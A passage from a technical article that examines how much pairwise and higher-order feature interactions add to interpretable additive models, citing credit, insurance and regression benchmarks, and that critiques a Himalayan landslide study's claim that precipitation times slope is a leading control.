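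Choosing the strongest pairs worked less well than LENS. With the same number of pairs, it gave a higher deviance at every sample size and in all 15 runs. For example, vehicle age and region formed the fourth strongest pair on average, but the second model never reproduced more than 21% of the pattern. In one split, the black box had learned a separate correction for new cars in each region, each based on a few hundred to a few thousand cars, and the second model had learned different ones.

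### Credit data with little to find

Gao and Sun also tested two credit datasets with 23 features each, and so 253 pairs. One has 10,459 credit applications (HELOC) and the other has 30,000 card holders (UCI credit). They measured log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened:

| | HELOC | UCI credit |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.5508 | 0.4312 |
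| With selected pairs | 0.5508 (2 pairs) | 0.4303 (about 5 pairs) |
| With all 253 pairs | 0.5915 | 0.4421 |
| Black box | 0.5633 | 0.4325 |

Selected interactions added nothing on HELOC and almost nothing on UCI credit. Adding every pair raised the loss more than switching to the black box did, probably because the model had to estimate 253 coefficients from about 2,800 applications or 8,000 card holders. A second table in the paper gives slightly lower losses for the black box, 0.5608 on HELOC and 0.4310 on UCI credit, which would put it about level with the additive model on UCI credit.

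The selected pairs also changed from one split to the next. On UCI credit, only one pair, a bill amount and the latest month's repayment status, appeared in all five splits. On HELOC, no pair did.

### Results across many datasets

The most direct evidence from several datasets comes from Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*. Their method, MJBoost, adds up many small units, each of which passes a sum of curves through another curve and so can combine several features. They also ran it with curves only, and with at most two features per unit. Their results imply the following reductions in root mean squared error:

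| Dataset | From adding pairs to curves | From then removing the limit of two features |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 58% | 24% |
| Airfoil noise | 53% | 39% |
| Concrete strength | 21% | 3% |
| California house prices | 15% | 5% |
| Power plant output | 8% | 3% |
| Abalone age | 1% | 2% |
| Diabetes progression | under 1% | under 1% |

An average over these datasets would describe none of them well. The datasets are also not a random sample, because Cheon and colleagues used them to design MJBoost.

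Larger benchmarks mostly compare a GA2M with a black box, which measures how much accuracy a model loses by leaving out interactions among three or more features. Cheon and colleagues compared the EBM, with its default pairs, with LightGBM, a boosted-tree package that isn't limited to pairs, on 35 regression datasets. LightGBM had the lower error on 30 of them, but its median advantage was only 6%, and on 13 datasets the two were within 5% of each other. LightGBM's error was more than 70% lower on three datasets, which covered video transcoding times, frame rates in computer games, and the verification of auctions. On these three, MJBoost also relied heavily on interactions among three or more features, which suggests that such interactions explain much of the gap. But Cheon and colleagues tuned LightGBM and left the EBM at its defaults, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

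The gap almost disappears in classification. On 32 yes-or-no tasks, the average AUROC was 0.895 for the EBM and 0.894 for LightGBM, and the two were within 0.01 of each other on 22 of them. Of the other ten, the EBM scored higher on the five with fewer than 750 cases, and LightGBM on the five with more than 1,100.

Other benchmarks agree that the gap is usually small, though they disagree about which model comes out ahead:

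- Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 model runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.
- *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) gives the EBM the best average rank on 40 datasets, 2.75 against 2.80 for LightGBM and 3.20 for XGBoost, another boosted-tree package. On the 24 real datasets, their average AUROCs differed by less than 0.002.
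- Jia and colleagues found that an EBM with four interactions chosen by TabDistill ranked above XGBoost on their regression datasets.

*xRFM* (2025) includes a less favourable leaderboard. It uses Elo ratings, which depend on how often each model beats the others. The best version of the EBM scored 1168, against 1377 for XGBoost and 1441 for CatBoost, a third boosted-tree package. Under the usual Elo formula, XGBoost would beat the EBM on about 77% of datasets. Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so these ratings don't show how large the gaps are. The leaderboard also measures how far each model falls short of the best one. On that measure the EBM scored 24.6% and XGBoost 14.0%, so some of the gaps must be substantial.

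Readers of benchmarks should also check whether the EBM included pairs. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) tested the EBM on 55 datasets with interactions switched off to save computation. According to the paper, this may understate what the EBM can do.

### Noise and sample size

A simple formula explains much of this variation. Let V be the interaction variance, and let σ² be the mean squared error of a model that includes the interaction. With plenty of data, the additive model's mean squared error is about σ² + V, so adding the interaction lowers it by the share

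V / (σ² + V)

Suppose a model's predictions have a variance of 100, and interactions account for 1 unit of that variance. Leaving out the interactions raises the root mean squared error by 22% if the noise variance σ² is 2, but by only 0.5% if σ² is 100. The same interaction can therefore be important in an engineering simulation, which has little noise, and have almost no effect on accuracy in predicting insurance claims or credit defaults, which are much noisier.

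Terms that account for a small share of the variance in a model's predictions can still have a large effect on its error. In the MJBoost models for the 35 regression datasets, main effects and pairs together typically reproduced 99.2% of the variance of the predictions. Removing the remaining terms raised the error by a median of 4%, but on the frame-rate data it raised the error about 21-fold. The frame rates have a standard deviation of 54.6 and the full model's error was only 0.2, so even a tiny missing part of the predictions was large compared with that error.

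Removing terms from a fitted model exaggerates their value because the remaining terms are not refitted. On one split of the airfoil data, removing all interactions among more than two features raised MJBoost's error from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels, while an EBM trained with pairs from the start had an error of 1.55.

With limited data, an interaction also has a cost, because the model has to estimate it. In ordinary least squares, k extra coefficients add about kσ²/n to the expected squared error, where n is the number of training cases. An interaction improves predictions only if

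n > kσ² / V

If V is 1% of σ², adding a single product coefficient improves predictions once there are more than about 100 cases. A free surface over an eight-by-eight grid has 49 coefficients after the main effects are removed, so it needs about 4,900. These figures assume that the analyst chose the pair in advance. Searching through many pairs requires more cases, as the credit results show, while penalties on the coefficients can reduce the number needed.

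An interaction can improve predictions even when the dataset is too small to establish that it exists. Under the formula, adding a single product breaks even when its true coefficient is one standard error from zero. For an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the 5% level, the coefficient must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which requires about eight times as many cases.

*The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) tests how much unnecessary interactions reduce accuracy on simulated data by restricting neural networks to the pairs of features that truly interact. For one type of network, the restriction raised the test score by 0.008 with 1,000 training cases but by only 0.003 with 4,000. Another type benefited less consistently and did worse with the restriction at 3,000 cases.

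But more data doesn't always help. The largest classification dataset that Cheon and colleagues tested had 96,320 cases, but it was so noisy that neither the EBM nor LightGBM exceeded an AUROC of 0.53.

### The scale of the model and of the score

How much interactions add also depends on the link function. In one simulation, Cheon and colleagues made the outcome the exponential of a sum of curves in three features, plus a little noise. The EBM's error was 0.206 of the true function's standard deviation, and MJBoost's was 0.017. But the logarithm of that function is additive, so an additive model with a log link could represent it without any interactions. In another simulation, the true function was a product of three features with means of zero. No link function makes that product additive, and it contains no pair effects, so the EBM did no better than always predicting the average.

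The size of the gap between models also depends on the accuracy measure. On a dataset of electricity prices, the difference in AUROC looks small, at 0.987 for LightGBM and 0.961 for the EBM. But LightGBM's log loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities and not just their order, was 43% lower, at 0.143 against 0.253.

### New conditions and small groups

A held-out test measures accuracy on cases like those in the training data. In the slope-stability example, a test on data without steep, saturated slopes would show no benefit from an interaction. If a wetter climate then saturated the steep slopes, the additive model would predict a failure index of 1.00 instead of 1.50. A more flexible model might not do better, because it would also lack data on such slopes. Gao and Sun point out that two models of the same type may extrapolate in the same wrong way, so replication does not rule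 out the error. Predictions for these slopes need data from other places or a formula based on the mechanics.

Averages also hide large errors in small groups, such as new cars of brand B12 in the French insurance data. For these cars, the black box predicted a claim rate 2.3 times what the separate effects of vehicle age and brand would give. The ratio was about 2.0 in a second model trained on other policies.

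Suppose such a group made up 1% of insured years, and a model predicted 0.45/2.3, or about 0.20 claims per year, instead of the 0.45 that new B12 cars actually had. The extra deviance for each year in the group would be

2 × [0.45 × log(2.3) − (0.45 − 0.20)] ≈ 0.24

Averaged over all policies, the improvement from the interaction is 0.0024, less than 1% of the total deviance. An insurer comparing the two models on average deviance might decide the interaction isn't worth the extra complexity, and then charge these drivers less than half of what their claims cost.

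An additive model fitted to the real portfolio would probably spread this error over more drivers. Because B12 accounts for 64% of the new cars, the model would raise its estimate for all new cars. It would then undercharge drivers of new B12 cars by less, but overcharge drivers of new cars of other brands.

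## Precipitation times slope in a landslide model

Khaled Youssef, Kevin Shao, Seulgi Moon and Louis Bouchard built a landslide model that takes products of features as extra inputs to an additive network. In *Landslide Susceptibility Modeling by Interpretable Neural Network*, they conclude that the product of precipitation and slope is a leading control on landslides in the easternmost Himalaya. Adding products made the model more accurate, but it is less clear that rain matters more on steeper ground, because a curve fitted to a product can consist mostly or entirely of main effects.

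### The landslides and the features

Youssef and colleagues mapped 2,289 landslides in 4,190 km² of mountains, mainly from satellite images taken in November 2017. The landslides cover 0.7% of the area. Each of three regions (Dibang, Lohit and the range front) has its own model. Dibang and Lohit run from the wet edge of the mountains into the drier interior.

Each 30-metre pixel has values for 15 features. Ten describe the terrain, including slope, elevation, local relief (the range of heights within 2.5 km) and aspect (the direction the ground faces). Two are distances to geological faults, one is river discharge, and two measure rain. The rain features are mean annual precipitation, which ranges from 0.6 to 7.5 metres, and the number of extreme rainfall events, which counts the days a year when rainfall exceeds the 90th percentile for that pixel's rainy days. By definition, about a tenth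 of rainy days are extreme everywhere, so this count mostly measures how often it rains, although the paper treats it as a measure of intensity.

### From 15 features to a sum of curves

The model is called a superposable neural network, and training it takes six steps:

1. Multiply every pair of features. The 105 products and the 15 original features make 120 candidate inputs.
2. Rank the candidates in a tournament. Put them in random groups, train a small network on each group, and remove inputs one at a time to find the one that contributes most to AUROC. That input earns a point. After several thousand groups, select inputs in order of their points.
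3. Train a deep network, called the teacher, on the selected inputs.
4. Train a tiny network to predict the teacher's output from the top-ranked input alone. Subtract its predictions, train the next input's network on what remains, and keep cycling through the inputs until the total stops improving. The paper calls this fractional knowledge distillation.
5. Add up the tiny networks for each input and fit one smooth curve to their sum.
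6. Add the curves to get a susceptibility score for each pixel.

The finished model is

score = Σⱼ Sⱼ(χⱼ), where Sⱼ(χⱼ) = cⱼ + Σₖ wⱼₖ exp(−(aⱼₖχⱼ + bⱼₖ)²)

Each χⱼ is a feature or a product of features, and each curve Sⱼ is a constant plus a few bell-shaped functions. A plot of each curve shows what its input contributes to a pixel's score.

Youssef and colleagues tested the method on an invented rule with four yes-or-no features, y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − 2x₁x₂x₃x₄. It found the three products in the formula and recovered their coefficients from 1,000 random cases. It also succeeded on a sum of curves in x₁, x₃ and x₁x₃. Both functions contain products, so the tests don't show whether the method would select a product when the true function is additive.

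### What the products added

The paper reports these AUROCs on test pixels:

| | Dibang | Range front | Lohit | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical slope-stability model | 0.756 | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.727 |
| Logistic regression | 0.869 | 0.795 | 0.880 | 0.848 |
| Network without products | 0.864 | 0.826 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| Network with products | 0.896 | 0.856 | 0.919 | 0.890 |
| Teacher network | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.922 | 0.920 |

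Feature products raised the mean AUROC by 0.034, or 4%. The paper attributes an improvement of 5–22% to them, but those figures are the full network's gains over logistic regression (5%) and the physical model (22%). Products account for about four fifths of the gain over logistic regression and about a fifth of the gain over the physical model.

The 0.034 gain comes from all the selected products together, including others such as aspect times relief. Youssef and colleagues do not report a model that leaves out only the rain–slope products, so their results do not show how much those products add.

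The paper also states that the network with products reached over 98% of the teacher's performance in all three regions, but the table gives 97% in Dibang, 94% at the range front and nearly 100% in Lohit.

The gain from products is still the study's best evidence of interactions, but 0.034 may overstate what interactions add. If the network without products were the best possible additive model, its curves would already contain every main effect, and any further gain would have to come from interactions. In Dibang and Lohit, however, it scored slightly below logistic regression, which uses a straight line for every feature except aspect. Flexible curves should normally do at least as well as straight lines, so the network without products may be a weak baseline.

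The paper's confidence intervals leave out the variation that would come from retraining the model or applying it to new terrain. For the network with products in Dibang, the 95% interval runs only from 0.898 to 0.902, but Youssef and colleagues obtained it by testing one trained model on ten random halves of the test pixels.

### How the study ranks the controls

Youssef and colleagues measure an input's importance as its average contribution over the pixels that the model classifies as landslides minus its average contribution over all other pixels. By this measure, precipitation times slope ranks first in Dibang, and extreme events times slope ranks first at the range front and in Lohit. Because the model is a sum, the differences for all the inputs add up exactly to the difference in average total score between the two groups.

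This ranking shows only which inputs raise the model's score, although the paper describes it as causal. In Dibang, the model flags 85% of landslide pixels and 21% of the others. Because landslides cover only about 0.5% of the region, about 98% of the flagged pixels contain no mapped landslide. Some of that ground may fail in future, but the ranking does not directly compare landslides with stable ground.

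Youssef and colleagues repeat the calculation in windows of 2.25 km² and compare slope with climate. Climate contributes more than slope in 74% of windows in Dibang and in 54% in each of the other regions. However, the original rainfall data have a resolution of about 5 km², so rain can hardly vary within a window, and precipitation times slope is close to slope multiplied by a constant. They also count aspect as a climate feature, because south-facing slopes receive moist air from the Bay of Bengal. Aspect can change from one pixel to the next, so it may account for much of the local importance of climate.

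### The physical explanation

Youssef and colleagues explain the rain–slope products with the slope-stability formula, FI = (S/S₀) × k(W), in which wetness multiplies the effect of slope. The curves for both products rise steeply and then flatten. They compare this flattening with the upper limit on k(W), which is 2 when the soil is saturated. They add that rain-triggered landslides show a similar pattern, while the frequency of earthquake-triggered landslides rises increasingly fast as slopes steepen. No earthquake above magnitude 5 hit the area in the 30 years before the mapping, so rain is a plausible main trigger.

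The formula does not always produce a rain–slope interaction, though. In the version used in the study, wetness itself depends on slope:

W = qA / (bT sin θ), up to a maximum of 1

Here q is rainfall, A is the area that drains through a contour of length b, T measures how easily water moves through the soil, and θ is the slope angle. Steep ground drains faster, so the same rain leaves it less wet. The next table, which is not in the paper, shows how much rain adds to the failure index with the study's threshold slope of 45 degrees:

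| | Moderate rain, qA/(bT) = 0.1 | Heavy rain, qA/(bT) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 0.2 | 0.068 | 0.20 |
| Gradient 0.6 | 0.065 | 0.57 |

Precipitation and slope barely interact in moderate rain, because faster drainage on the steep slope offsets the multiplication of precipitation by slope. The interaction appears in heavy rain, when the gentle slope is already saturated.

Youssef and colleagues suggest that rain soaking in locally matters more than water draining from upslope, since neither drainage area nor discharge was a dominant control. If wetness depends only on local rain, the formula gives an interaction at all amounts of rain. They caution that their coarse maps may have hidden the effect of drainage.

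The limit on k(W) does not fully explain why the curves flatten, because once soil is saturated, the failure index is 2S/S₀, which keeps rising with slope. The curves may also flatten because the network's score runs from 0 to 1, so the curve of a strong predictor has to flatten somewhere.

The physical model's accuracy also provides little support for the explanation. Its mean AUROC is 0.727, compared with 0.718 for slope alone. Including wetness improved predictions in Dibang but made them worse in Lohit. Youssef and colleagues note that they lacked the field measurements to calibrate the model, and that uncalibrated physical models often predict poorly over large regions.

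The paper lists several other limits. The features are long-term averages, so they cannot link a landslide to a particular storm. The satellite images do not show when each landslide happened or what type it was. The elevation data have a resolution of 90 metres. The main factors controlling landslides may also differ in other regions.

### Main effects inside the product

The study's supplementary tables make it possible to estimate how much of each rain–slope product is interaction. The paper does not make this calculation. It uses the earlier formula for a product's variance and assumes that rain and slope are independent, that rain is spread evenly over its range in each region, and that the standard deviation of slope is half its mean:

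| | Dibang | Range front | Lohit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked product | Precipitation × slope | Extreme events × slope | Extreme events × slope |
| Range of the rain feature | 1.4–7.3 m a year | 9.9–14.1 a year | 3.8–12.2 a year |
| Pure interaction's share of the product's variance | 9% | 1% | 6% |
| AUROC of the rain feature alone | 0.756 | 0.585 | 0.627 |
| AUROC of slope alone | 0.698 | 0.696 | 0.760 |

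If slopes varied more, the shares could rise to at most 13%, 1% and 8%. The independence assumption is reasonable because the correlations between slope and these rain features are between −0.14 and 0.12.

At the range front, the number of extreme events varies so little that its product with slope has a correlation of about 0.98 with slope itself. Slope alone also predicts landslides there much better than the number of extreme events does. We would therefore expect the product to rank high even if slope mattered and rain made little difference.

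These shares describe the raw product, while the network fits a curve to it, which can increase or reduce the interaction. If the curve is a logarithm, the interaction disappears. A curve that rises and then flattens can have a similar effect. Suppose the contribution is u/(u + 1.8), where u is precipitation in metres times the gradient:

| | 2 m of rain | 6 m of rain | Added by rain |
|---|---|---|---|
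| Gradient 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Gradient 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gradient 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Rain adds the same amount at gradients of 0.3 and 0.9, so those two rows show no interaction. At a gradient of 2.7 it adds less, because the curve has begun to flatten. For this curve, the mixed derivative is positive when u is below 1.8 and negative above that. The study's curves also flatten, so the effect of rain could shrink on the steepest, wettest ground.

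The division of credit among rain, slope and their product is also ambiguous if the model includes all three as separate inputs. For any number a, subtracting a·log(PS) from the product's curve and adding a·log(P) and a·log(S) to the single-feature curves leaves every prediction unchanged, but can make the product look more or less important. The paper describes the contributions as exact, which is true of the fitted curves, but other curves could give the same predictions with different contributions.

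### How selection favours products

The tournament may favor products even when features do not interact. A product of rain and slope carries information about both features in a single input. The separate features could match it only if both were in the same group, which is unlikely with 120 candidates. With groups of ten, for example, only about 1 in 200 of the groups that contain the product would also contain both rain and slope. The product could therefore beat whichever of the two was present simply because it carries both main effects.

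The distillation step could then reinforce this advantage. Each cycle starts with the top-ranked input, so the model can attribute to it any signal it shares with later inputs. Smaller steps divide the shared signal more evenly, as in the Explainable Boosting Machine. Youssef and colleagues use tiny networks and short training runs, which should reduce the imbalance, but they don't test other input orders.

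### Standardisation and the missing link function

Whether a product contains main effects also depends on when the features were standardised. The paper states that all features have a mean of zero and a variance of one, but not whether they were standardised before or after multiplication. If rain and slope were standardised first, their product would be nearly all interaction, since they are almost uncorrelated. But dry, gentle ground would then have the same product as wet, steep ground, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A curve that rises with the product would raise susceptibility in both places, and other terms would have to cancel the effect on dry, gentle ground.

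The features were more likely multiplied first. The test with yes-or-no features multiplies their original values, and the physical explanation makes sense only if a high product means wet, steep ground. The products would then contain the main effects estimated above.

The network has no link function. It adds the curves directly to get a score between 0 and 1, and learns them from a teacher whose output is on the same scale. Effects that are additive in log-odds, as in logistic regression, generally interact on the 0-to-1 scale, so some products may have improved the network by making up for the missing link function. This could also help explain why the network without products did no better than logistic regression in two regions.

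### Neighbouring ground and coarse rainfall

To test the models, Youssef and colleagues divide each region into a pattern of large and small squares. They train on the large squares, which cover about 70% of the area, and test on the small ones, so that both sets represent the whole region. But a test square lies next to training squares with similar terrain and often the same rainfall value. The AUROC therefore measures how well a model fills gaps in a mapped region, and accuracy in an unmapped valley could be much lower.

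The three regions are also not fully independent. Dibang and the range front overlap by about 620 km², and the shared area contains 592 landslides, 62% of those in Dibang. Finding rain–slope products in both regions is therefore only a partial replication, and Lohit provides a better check.

The coarse rainfall data are a more serious problem for estimating an interaction. The study area has about 4.7 million pixels but only about 840 rainfall cells, and neighbouring cells have similar values. The model can learn how the effect of slope varies with rain only by comparing wetter places with drier ones, which also differ in other ways. In Dibang, the wet range front has metasedimentary rocks and the drier interior has crystalline rocks. If slope matters more on metasedimentary rock, a rain–slope product could reflect that difference, because rock type is not one of the 15 features.

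Distance from the main mountain-front fault has a correlation of about −0.83 with precipitation in both Dibang and Lohit. Distance times slope was also available to the model, but this product poorly represents a slope effect that is strongest near the fault, because it is zero at the fault on gentle and steep ground alike. A fairer test would compare precipitation times slope with a free surface over distance and slope.

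The landslide map may also be biased towards wet, steep ground. Youssef and colleagues used a neural network to help detect landslides, and its inputs included precipitation, slope, wetness and the failure index as well as satellite images. If the detector learned to associate landslides with wet, steep ground, it may have labelled more unclear patches there as landslides. The susceptibility model would then recover part of the detector's rule. Experts corrected the map, and over 90% of the landslides larger than four pixels matched those mapped by hand, so any bias is probably small for larger landslides. Refitting the susceptibility model to the 1,673 landslides mapped by hand would show whether the product's rank depends on the detector.

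### Comparisons that would test the interaction

The landslide maps, features and code are public, so other researchers could run the missing comparisons. All of the models should use the same 15 features and the same training and test squares:

- **An additive model with flexible curves and a logit link.** It could represent the logarithms of rain and slope without a product. If it matched the network's AUROC of 0.890, there would be little reason to think that the products capture interactions.
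- **The same model with a purified rain–slope surface.** The surface would show where the two features interact, and the change in accuracy would show how much the interaction adds.
- **A GA2M that chooses among all 105 pairs.** This would show whether rain and slope still rank highly once main effects no longer count towards a pair's score.
- **The study's own network without the rain–slope products.** If accuracy barely changed, the model would not need them, however highly they rank.

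Testing on whole valleys left out of training would show whether a rain–slope interaction holds in new places. Training in Dibang and testing in Lohit would be a harder test, because rain and geology are correlated differently in the two regions.

### Rain and slope in other landslide models

Studies that use the Explainable Boosting Machine have not yet filled this gap. In *Explainable Boosting Machines for Slope Failure Spatial Predictive Modeling*, Maxwell and colleagues (2021) fitted the model to slope failures in four regions of West Virginia. It was about as accurate as random forests and support vector machines, and more accurate than logistic regression. The model included some pairs of features, but all the features describe the shape of the terrain, so it could not include a rain–slope term. They left the effect of adding interaction terms to future work.

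The West Virginia study also shows that correlated features are hard to rank. A published review of the Maxwell paper notes that slope was the most important feature in three regions but near the bottom in the fourth. The features included slope averaged over windows of three sizes and several measures of roughness. These overlap with slope, so much of its importance could have been assigned to them, just as it could be to a rain–slope product in the Himalaya.

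Caleca, Confuorto and colleagues (2024) do include rain in *Shifting from traditional landslide occurrence modeling to scenario estimation*. They studied 630 shallow landslides from a storm in central Italy in September 2022, dividing the area into 2,049 hillsides bounded by streams and ridges. They chose the model's only interaction term themselves, pairing the storm's rainfall as a share of the annual average with the rainfall over the previous 30 days. This term was among the more important ones, but all the reported tests include it, so they don't show how much it improved accuracy.

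Surprisingly, the most negative values in the heat map for this pair occur where the storm was most extreme and the previous month had less than 90 mm of rain. Caleca and colleagues point out that no hillside in the data had that combination. Every hillside in the highest range of storm rainfall had received at least 118 mm in the previous month, so the model is extrapolating in that part of the heat map.

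The final model could not include the usual rain–slope term, which pairs rain with average slope, because feature selection removed average slope. Average slope varied too little between hillsides to help predict landslides. Feature selection kept the standard deviation of slope within each hillside, one of the four least important features, but Caleca and colleagues did not pair it with rain.

The Italian study shows more clearly how much the choice of test area can matter. The model's mean AUROC was 0.86 when the test hillsides were chosen at random, but 0.60 when the test set was a whole block of neighbouring hillsides, with individual blocks ranging from 0.50 to 0.94. Caleca and colleagues think the lower average understates the model's performance, because some blocks contained very few landslides and others contained so many that too few were left for training. Even so, a drop this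 large is a reason for caution about accuracy measured on squares that border the training data.

More recent work does not test the interaction either. Caleca, Confuorto and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling landslide susceptibility through a glass-box machine learning*, summarise the same Italian model. Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) examine road cuts and the direction that slopes face in East Cairo.

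Leaving out a rain–slope term matters most when a model is used to predict the effects of a different storm. Caleca and colleagues made new landslide maps by setting storm rainfall everywhere to 8% and then 18% of the annual average. In their model, a change in storm rainfall shifts the log-odds of a landslide by the same amount on all hillsides with the same starting storm rainfall and the same rain over the previous month, whatever their slope. The maps therefore cannot show steep ground responding more strongly than gentle ground in log-odds, even if it does in reality.
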